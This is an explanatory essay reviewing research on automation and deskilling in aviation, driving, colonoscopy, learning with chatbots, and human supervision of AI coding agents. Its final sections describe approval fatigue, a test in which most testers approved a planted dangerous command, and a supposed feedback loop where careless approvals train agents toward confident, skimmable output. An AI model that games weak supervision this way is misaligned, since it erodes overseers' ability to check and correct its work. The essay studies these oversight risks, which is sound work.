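The co-pilot had never had a chance to learn high-altitude handling, so he could not have lost that skill, even though his large, sustained movements of the stick look like poor hand flying. The accident is weaker evidence of deskilling than people often take it to be. It is much stronger evidence for Bainbridge's more general point that automation tends to hand over control when the task is hardest, to people who haven't practised it. More hand flying on ordinary approaches might have helped this crew, but it would not have taught them how an A330 behaves at 38,000 feet or why its stall warning had stopped.

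A similar failure in a simulator suggests that other crews would also have struggled. Casner and colleagues blocked the airspeed system for their 747 pilots, and 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Then 14 lowered the nose, but only 5 added thrust. Half of the pilots resolved the problem within two warnings, while the other half needed between 4 and 13. Pilots whose airlines had them practise puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because the airlines used the same few failures each time. Pilots whose minds had wandered more earlier in the session tended to get more warnings, with a correlation of 0.76, though a few pilots could account for much of that in such a small group.

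### Does more automation make failures worse?

Pilots' skills fade over months or years, but people can lose awareness of a situation within a single session. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules. They varied how much of the decision the program made, then made it fail. When the program had made more of the decision, people understood the situation less well and took longer to decide without it. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people passively watching instead of working on the problem, and found that keeping them partly in control reduced the loss of awareness.

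Many researchers expect more automation to improve performance while everything works and to worsen it when the automation fails. De Winter and colleagues call this the "lumberjack hypothesis", since taller trees fall harder. A 2014 meta-analysis tested it by combining 18 experiments, ranking the versions in each from least to most automated and correlating the ranks with performance. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that performance always improved as automation increased, and −1 that it always got worse. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after people had to take over.

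The second number comes from nine experiments, five of which found that more automation made takeovers worse. The trade-off looked much steeper when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, with a correlation of −0.90 for takeovers. But that figure seems to rest on only two experiments, both by the same three researchers. The meta-analysis also recorded only whether each effect was statistically significant, so a large effect counted the same as a small one. If the steeper trade-off is real, designers could let the computer diagnose a fault but leave the response to the operator.

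Researchers who study nuclear control rooms dispute the general claim. They did not find the trade-off when they tested licensed operators in full-scale plant simulators. They argue that complex plants differ in kind from simple laboratory tasks, so laboratory results can't be extrapolated to predict how plant operators will perform. Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, and argues that simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others can answer some of the doubts about using it in design.

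Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement:

- Most laboratory participants were students who had learned the task shortly before. Licensed operators have years of experience, work in crews and follow written procedures.
- In the laboratory takeovers, the automation broke down completely and left one person to do its task. A plant has many automatic systems, and when one fails the others usually keep working.
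- "More automation" has a clear meaning when a program either recommends an answer or carries it out, but it is harder to rank the designs of a whole control room.
- Researchers can rarely recruit more than a few licensed crews, and a study of a few crews can miss a moderate effect.

The first three differences would mean that the trade-off is weaker in real plants, while the last would mean that the control-room researchers failed to detect it. Testing licensed crews on the sudden, total failures used in laboratories would help distinguish these explanations. For now, it is reasonable to expect a trade-off when one person supervises one automated task, but a plant designer should not assume that every increase in automation makes operators worse at handling failures.

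The amount of automation may also matter less than what operators can see of it. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a nuclear-plant study in which operators supervised better when they could see which automatic components were running, how they worked and how they interacted. This supports Norman's argument that people often blame automation for problems caused by poor feedback.

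None of these experiments measured deskilling as the word is used here, because they were too short for people to lose skills built up over a career. Control-room operators may have lost manual skill over the years, but there is much less direct evidence about them than about pilots.

A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), found automation bias in experts as well as novices. Training and instructions had not prevented it. One reason may be that people check less. De Winter and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, in which operators who followed more wrong advice were also less likely to look at the raw data. More manual practice won't help an operator who never looks at the readings that contradict the computer.

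### Sharing the wheel or handing it over

Drivers have less training than pilots or plant operators, and usually less time to respond to a problem. A pilot at cruising altitude may have minutes to understand what is wrong, while a car can leave its lane in a couple of seconds. According to de Winter and colleagues, in 2019 Zhang and colleagues documented 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from cars that let them do other things while the car drives. Some drivers in such experiments fail to take over in time.

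Researchers disagree about whether this is a reason to avoid handing control back and forth altogether. In traded control, the car and the driver take turns steering, while in shared control both steer at once. One form of shared control, called haptic, applies gentle forces to the steering wheel that the driver can follow or resist. The same software can calculate the path for both traded and shared control.

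Evidence for sharing control includes a 2008 simulator experiment in which the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Every driver who had handed over control went off the road, while drivers who had been sharing it stayed in their lane. Abbink argues that drivers should share control for as long as they are responsible for catching the car's errors. A driver whose hands are on the wheel can feel what the software is about to do and where it is performing poorly, and is already involved in the driving when they need to take over.

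De Winter disagrees with his co-author. He points out that total sensor failures just before curves are rare, and that shared control usually improves driving only slightly. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers stayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with haptic guidance and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which reduces the safety gain. Shared control might also cause deskilling, because studies of motor learning have found that physically guiding people's movements can stop them from learning. No long-term study has compared deskilling under shared and traded control.

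De Winter's main argument is that keeping a person involved can cause more accidents than it prevents. In a simulated emergency, automatic steering always avoided a pedestrian when it worked. If it worked in 99 of every 100 emergencies and steered into oncoming traffic in the other one, 1,000 emergencies would produce 10 collisions. There would be 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance, because drivers often interfered with correct steering or did not steer enough themselves.

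But this calculation applies to emergency systems, which act for a moment while the driver is already driving. Having such a system doesn't lead drivers to stop watching the road for an hour. Abbink therefore wants to leave these systems out of the comparison, and de Winter accuses him of dismissing traded control's best example. The calculation is a good argument for automatic emergency steering and braking, but it doesn't show that people can safely supervise a car that does all the ordinary driving.

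Petermeijer, the third author, thinks the answer depends on how much warning the car can give. On a simple motorway, the car may detect well in advance that it is reaching its limits, so the driver has time to take over. One Mercedes-Benz system lets drivers read or work on certain motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and gives them ten seconds' notice. In a city, nobody knows in advance how much time there will be, so he thinks drivers should share control with the car or at least keep their hands near the wheel. This is sensible, but his graph of how safety varies with the complexity of the road is a hypothesis. Few studies have compared sharing control with handing it over using the same software. In one that did, on a test track, the car steered uncomfortably close to a parked car, and drivers preferred pushing back against the wheel to switching the system off.

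Data from partly automated cars already on the road are inconclusive. US carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technologies between July 2021 and May 2022, but without the distance driven, this number can't show whether the cars were safer than ordinary ones. Another study found that drivers felt comfortable doing other things with partial automation on, even though they also experienced safety-critical events. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation on. Some found that it disrupted their mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Automation can also improve drivers' situation awareness if they have a reason to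 stay attentive, probably because it frees up attention.

There is very little evidence that drivers are losing skill, as opposed to attention. Some Tesla users told interviewers that they felt uncomfortable or somewhat scared when they went back to an ordinary car. This could reflect lost skill, lost confidence or a more accurate view of how dangerous driving is. In a 1958 experiment, people learned to keep a model aeroplane pointed straight ahead, then had no practice for one or two years. They performed worse when they returned, but recovered in about 15 minutes. If driving is similar, a driver who goes back to an ordinary car will soon regain any lost skill, but one who has to take over from the automation just before a curve won't have time to do so.

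### How flying got safer anyway

Flying has become much safer while automation has spread. The MIT researcher Arnold Barnett calculated that the worldwide risk of an airline passenger being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Automation explains only part of this improvement, but any loss of pilots' skill has been too small, or has mattered too rarely, to cancel it out.

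Safety can improve even as people get worse at taking over from automation. Suppose that pilots flying entirely by hand have 10 accidents per million flights. Automation then handles all but 20 flights per million, on which the pilots have to take over. If well-practised pilots crash on 1 in 20 of those flights, there will be 1 accident per million flights. If out-of-practice pilots crash on 1 in 4, there will be 5. That is still half the original number, although these pilots are five times as likely to crash when they take over.

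Automation would have made an airline in this position safer, even though lost skill caused four of its five remaining accidents. That improvement is a reason to keep the automation, but the airline would still benefit from practice, because with both automation and skilled pilots it would have had one accident instead of five. If pilots had to take over more than 40 times per million flights, those who were out of practice would have more accidents than pilots who had never had automation.

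Researchers can rarely separate these effects using accident data. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes compared incident reports about unstable approaches that pilots had flown by hand, and found no significant difference between traditional and highly automated cockpits. This is some evidence against a large loss of skill. But reporting was voluntary, so a difference in how often pilots report incidents could hide a difference in how well they fly.

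Regulators have taken the risk seriously but have not measured it well. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. Existing rules already required pilots to have made recent takeoffs and landings. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually.

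## Does AI assistance weaken the skills of the people who use it?

US regulators could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, but some hospitals know how well their doctors do one skilled task without AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check a patient's large bowel for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can now draw a box around a suspected growth on the doctor's screen.

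When people say that AI makes its users better or worse, they may mean any of four things:

- Performance with the aid is how often the doctor finds an adenoma while the software is on.
- Loss of an existing skill means that an experienced doctor has become worse at finding adenomas without the software.
- Failure to acquire a skill means that a trainee who learned with the software never became as good without it as other trainees did.
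- Lower effort or confidence means that doctors look less carefully, or feel less able, when the software is off, even though they could still do the job as well as before.

Plenty of evidence shows how people perform with AI assistance. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with the software and 36.7 percent without it. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a US study of over 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at veterans' facilities that received the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at those that did not. But Zhou's own unit at Stanford saw no improvement in a three-month trial and stopped using the software.

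These results don't show whether the doctors' own skills are changing. As Gan and Gan point out, a person can do better with a tool today while learning less from the work, and a test taken with the tool can't show that. An editorial on the US study warned that trainees could come to rely on the software, which would hide their lack of skill until the software was taken away.

### Detection with the software off

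*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares what doctors found in colonoscopies done without AI software before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial. Once the software was in place, the date of an examination determined whether it was used, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

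The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent (226 of 795) before the software arrived and 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

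A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes, and a lot changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those done with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were a little younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it.

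Recorded differences between the patients explain very little of the fall in the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 14.8 percent of patients under 60 and 35.6 percent of older ones. For age alone to lower the overall rate by six points, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, but the median age only fell from 62 to 59. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarming symptoms, the estimated effect hardly changed.

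However, adjustment can only account for recorded differences. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. The doctors may have hurried because they had so many more patients to see.

Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the patients were comparable, an effective aid should have raised the rate above its earlier level. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

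Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They argue that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, the unaided doctors in randomised trials may be performing below their normal standard, which would exaggerate the software's benefit. Zhou replies that this is difficult to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the unaided doctors had been using AI at other times.

Some of the fall may have been chance. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7 percent, and by less at the two centres where it was lowest. The five female endoscopists' rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and the 14 male endoscopists' rate from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. Doctors who have an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, whatever software they use, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large drops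 at the best centres.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) relays another criticism, that neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, fell significantly. The first half of this criticism is weak. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, the same proportion as the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance for that measure. The second half is more persuasive. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so any adenomas the doctors were missing were probably not the most dangerous ones.

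A comparison group would have settled many of these doubts. The US study had 97 facilities without the software, but the Polish study had none, so nobody knows whether detection also fell that winter at centres that had not installed it.

### Lost skill or less careful looking?

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using it on other days and may have got used to waiting for a box to appear. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less around the screen when AI helped them, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades.

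In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a kinder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Such reallocation may well happen, but the Polish study does not show it, contrary to the letter's claim, because nobody measured where the doctors' attention went.

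Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how endoscopists perform after AI software is taken away. Mori worked on both studies. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

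| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than they had before getting it.

This is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the software, perhaps because some of them disliked it, and people who hardly rely on an aid are unlikely to lose skill by using it. The confidence interval for this group's final rate is also wide, from about 23 to 31 percent, so it does not exclude a fall almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained an average of 17 months' experience between the first and last phases, which could have concealed some loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer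 colonoscopies in the last phase. The study also left out small polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after the software is removed. A temporary effect would fit a change in habits better than a loss of skill, though doctors might also lose some skill and quickly regain it with practice. It would still matter to patients, because many clinics could have AI in some rooms or on some days and not others, as was the case when the Polish doctors found less.

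A larger study of that arrangement found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed the software in half of its rooms. In the rooms without it, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved further, and the others stayed about the same. The improvement might have come from three years of ordinary practice, and the patients in the two kinds of room may not have been comparable even after matching. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that 1.8 percent of the patients examined without AI had invasive cancers, compared with 0.7 percent of those examined with it, and attributed the gap to unmeasured differences between the groups.

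*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the research on deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent, which is fair. The Polish result is a good reason to measure how well doctors detect lesions without AI wherever hospitals use it, but the result does not establish that doctors lose the skill.

### Do people learn less with AI?

Experienced endoscopists learned their skill long before AI could help them. A student who starts with AI may never acquire the skill. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues call this "never-skilling" in *AI as Teammate* (2026). They distinguish it from deskilling and from "mis-skilling", in which a student learns something wrong and mistakes it for real competence. Researchers can study learning experimentally by randomly giving AI to some beginners and not to others.

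In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 354 Americans online to solve 15 fraction problems. Some could use the AI model GPT-5 for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57 percent of these problems and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

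The first experiment had a flaw that exaggerated the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach 3 by copying its answers. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed about a quarter of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members.

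They fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. Among the 585 people they analysed, the AI group solved 71 percent of the final problems and the control group 77 percent. The gap was still statistically significant but only about a third as large. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

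Liu and colleagues then asked the people in the AI group how they had used it:

| Group | People | Solved at the end | Skipped at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly got answers from the AI | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked the AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had the AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group without AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that answers harm learning while hints are harmless. Those who ignored the AI (third row) did much better than the control group, although neither group had any help. They were probably more capable or more determined to begin with, even though there was no significant difference on the easy problems at the start. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less interested in the task from the beginning.

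The results of these experiments reflect some mixture of missed learning and lower effort rather than the loss of an existing skill, since 15 minutes with a chatbot can't undo years of arithmetic. The control group had just worked through a dozen problems, seeing the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had skipped that practice. Effort may have mattered a lot, because the researchers paid people the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so it isn't clear whether the difference would last until the next day.

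A school experiment provides better evidence that the form of the help matters. As Liu and colleagues describe it, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, and these students later did worse on their own. A version that guided students through the work like a tutor did less harm, but still some. The researchers chose at random which kind of help each student got, so differences in motivation can't explain the result.

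There is less evidence about programmers. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance affected how well people learned a programming library (a collection of ready-made code), and the effect depended on how they used the AI. Liu and colleagues count this among the studies with small samples. The experiment concerns learning a skill, and Gan and Gan caution against using it to estimate how quickly experienced programmers lose one.

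As evidence of mis-skilling, Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students read misleading explanations written by AI. Their diagnoses were less accurate than those of students who got no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched whether they were right. This shows that bad advice misleads people while they can see it. To show that the students had learned something false, researchers would have to test them later without the explanations.

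### Surveys and brain recordings

Some widely discussed studies did not measure skill. Margondai and colleagues summarise a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which 319 office workers and other professionals described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey measured only how much effort people remembered making. It may also be sensible to think less about an easy task that the AI does well.

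Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with an AI model, a search engine or no help. According to Margondai and colleagues, people with more help had weaker connectivity between brain regions, and 83 percent of the AI users in the first session could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. These results don't show that AI use made people worse writers, because people who do less of the writing would be expected to show less brain activity related to writing and to remember less of the result. Other researchers have since documented problems with the study's analysis and reporting in a published comment, and Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at most".

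For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4 to 95.7 percent. The surveys also included four mathematical problems, and accuracy fell from 95.2 percent on the simplest to 47.8 percent on the most complex, where people were far more confident in their answers than they should have been.

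Accuracy fell between easy problems and hard ones, so the fall is not evidence that anyone's ability declined. The surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, some people joined or left between rounds, and there was no control group. A change in confidence over the six months could reflect who answered. It could also be an improvement, if people who had overestimated themselves became more realistic.

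Designers' worries are even weaker evidence. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* analysed more than 120 articles and 1,575 Reddit comments about using AI to design websites and apps. Many writers were enthusiastic about handing over repetitive work, while some feared that designers would lose essential skills. Those fears may be justified, but the study did not test designers' skills.

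### From producing to evaluating

Generative AI also changes which skills people need. A programmer who used to write code now spends more time checking whether the AI's code is right. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) calls this the production-to-evaluation shift and compares it to plant operators' move from controlling a process to monitoring it. Some programmers told researchers that working with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot felt like a "proofreading task".

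Evaluating AI output is hard partly because the evaluator did not write it. Someone who writes a program knows which parts were tricky and which assumptions they made, so when it fails they have a good idea where to look. Simkute and colleagues cite programmers who lacked this intuition for AI-generated code and ended up rewriting it or throwing it away. Doctors who rely on AI to write medical records may likewise have to spend time recovering details of the patient's history that they would otherwise have remembered.

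The amount of output makes this worse, because AI can produce a whole program or several alternatives at once. Some programmers coped by scanning the suggestions for familiar keywords and structures, which is quick but can miss subtle errors in code that looks right.

In one experiment that Simkute and colleagues describe, programmers using Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than those using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. That tool was far weaker than today's, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether AI now saves time. But if the mistakes that better AI still makes are harder to see, people still need skill to evaluate its work. Tsim and colleagues cite research in which people who relied more on AI became less accurate at detecting its errors but no less confident.

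Experienced programmers can often spot a mistake because they have made it themselves and spent an afternoon looking for it. If AI writes the code from the start of someone's career, they may never get that practice. This is Bainbridge's irony again, except that programmers have to evaluate the AI's work every day rather than only in an emergency. The problem is worse when an AI agent does the whole task and a person only approves its actions.

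A programmer can still run automated tests on code they could not have written, just as a plant operator can see that a tank is about to overflow. The shift is most worrying where the output is hard to check, as with a diagnosis or a legal argument. Even there, doing the work routinely may not be the only way to learn. Gan and Gan, who model skill loss mathematically, note that simulations, exercises and independent diagnosis might replace it. They cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did.

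### Skills people can afford to lose

Earlier technologies caused similar fears, and some of those fears were wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a meta-analysis of more than 400,000 older adults in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This finding is less convincing, because people in cognitive decline may stop using technology. However, people who habitually used satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years.

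Generative AI might differ from calculators because a chatbot can decide what to calculate as well as do the arithmetic, while a calculator leaves that decision to the student. Margondai and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis with little support so far. It fits the school experiment, where a tutor that left students more of the work did them less harm.

The benefits of software can also outweigh the loss of a skill. Suppose a hospital's doctors find adenomas in 30 percent of examinations before it buys the software. Afterwards they find them in 38 percent with the software and only 24 percent without it. If they use the software in a fraction *p* of examinations, the overall rate is 38*p* + 24(1 − *p*), which is above 30 whenever *p* is more than about 0.43. A hospital that nearly always uses the software would find adenomas much more often than before, despite the lost skill, but one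 that uses it for a third of its patients would find them less often.

This calculation assumes that the software finds everything the doctors used to find. In the US study, the software did not increase the detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. It also can't mark a growth hidden in a fold of the bowel if the doctor never brings it into the camera's view. Doctors who became less thorough because the software is good at finding ordinary adenomas could miss more of the lesions it is bad at finding. Losing a skill is safe only if nobody needs it to work without the aid or to notice what the aid has missed.

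Some AI assistance may even help people learn the skill it takes over. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it. In the first 1,000 examinations each performed after training, all without AI, the AI-trained endoscopists found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained endoscopists also found more sessile lesions (12.5 against 7.1 percent) and seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel.

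This comparison is less precise than it looks. It covered 6,000 patients but only three doctors on each side, so one careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the difference. But the software could plausibly help trainees learn, because they still had to steer the camera and search the bowel themselves, and each box immediately showed them what a possible polyp looked like. The people who copied answers to fraction problems from GPT-5 also saw correct answers, but they had not tried to work them out first.

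## Can people supervise AI agents?

A person can read a chatbot's single answer, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before it finishes a task, and the person in charge has to decide which to examine. Programmers have a lot of experience of this. Claude, an AI model, wrote over 90 percent of the code contributions at its developer, Anthropic, in September 2026, according to the stock-market filing described in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

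That figure doesn't show how much of the code a person read, but reading all of it can be a full-time job. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a programmer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they started using agents. At 400 lines an hour, reading that much would take 25 to 50 hours a week.

### A session with a coding agent

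Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to let customers download their past orders. The developer keeps a file of standing instructions for an AI agent, which lists the software it may not use and the folders it may not delete. The developer describes the task, and the agent drafts a plan that would load every order at once. This could overload the database, so the developer asks for smaller batches.

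Developers put a lot of effort into planning because it saves them supervision later. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes some developers who use several agents to build a plan, so that disagreements between the agents expose weak assumptions.

The agent then starts work and asks for permission to create a file, run a test and install some software. In March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, still asked by default before writing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The developer agrees each time. The thirtieth request, to empty a temporary folder, looks much like the earlier ones, but the folder's name is wrong and the command would delete customers' invoices.

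As the agent works, it produces a long log of its reasoning, searches and failed attempts. The developer could follow the log, but they have other agents running. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to.

At the end the developer gets 1,200 changed lines in 14 files, a confident summary and a list of passed tests. They notice that the download leaves out refunds and ask the agent to fix it. The agent changes five files, two of them unrelated to refunds, so the developer has to start the review again.

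Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about this kind of work in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. They talked most about reviewing the finished work, and used several shortcuts to make that manageable:

- They judged the work by the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
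- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, although agents sometimes write the tests too.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists and function names for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying of these, because developers then check its work least where they are least able to notice mistakes. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but reading code is of limited use to someone who can't recognise the mistakes in it.

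Others were stricter. One participant approved every line of serious work individually, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code behaved. Some let agents run freely on prototypes but checked the code carefully when it had to fit into an existing system.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the shortcuts may partly reflect one company's habits. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to check afterwards, so the interviews probably understate how hard it is to supervise an agent that works for hours.

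### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Passi also wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, with Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires.

A supervisor has to know what the agent is doing, judge whether each step is appropriate and understand the work well enough to intervene. But an agent produces more information than anyone can keep up with and keeps asking for decisions that are nearly always routine, so people start to approve without thinking. Because they do less of the work themselves, they also get less practice at the judgement they need. Most of them are trying to finish a task of their own at the same time, which gives them another reason to approve.

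As with pilots, attention would lapse much faster than professional skill. A person's understanding of a particular program would fade over the course of a project, more slowly than attention but faster than skill. The evidence is strongest for the lapse in attention.

Approval fatigue occurs when people get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. This rate is weak evidence of fatigue on its own, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9 percent of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous. Users also reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they aren't agreeing to everything. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

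Anthropic also ran a more informative test, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in a test environment. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

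Fatigue could explain that drop, but it doesn't easily explain why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command early on. They may already have been in the habit of approving requests, misunderstood the commands or not cared what happened to a test environment. Developers protecting their own projects might do better. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

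Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with its own automated check. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes another coding agent, also write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but they too were launching an automated reviewer.

There is some evidence that people who use coding agents lose their understanding of the program. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues (2026) in which agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the program without the agent. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code and 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review.

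The evidence that supervising agents erodes professional skill is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on studies of other kinds of AI use, including the disputed brain recordings of people writing essays. According to Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If that much use erodes their skill, researchers should be able to detect the loss within a few years by testing them without the agent.

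### Careless approvals as training data

AI companies often train models on human feedback, which makes the models more likely to produce what people approve of. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop. A tired supervisor approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim. The company counts the approval as a success and trains the agent on it, so the next version produces more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans, which supervisors check even less carefully.

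Suppose an alert supervisor approves 90 percent of sound plans and 20 percent of flawed ones, a difference of 70 percentage points. A tired supervisor approves 88 percent of sound plans and 80 percent of flawed ones, a difference of 8 points. If a confident tone raises approval by 10 points with either supervisor, training on the alert supervisor's approvals will mostly reward sound plans, but training on the tired supervisor's will reward a confident tone slightly more than a sound plan.

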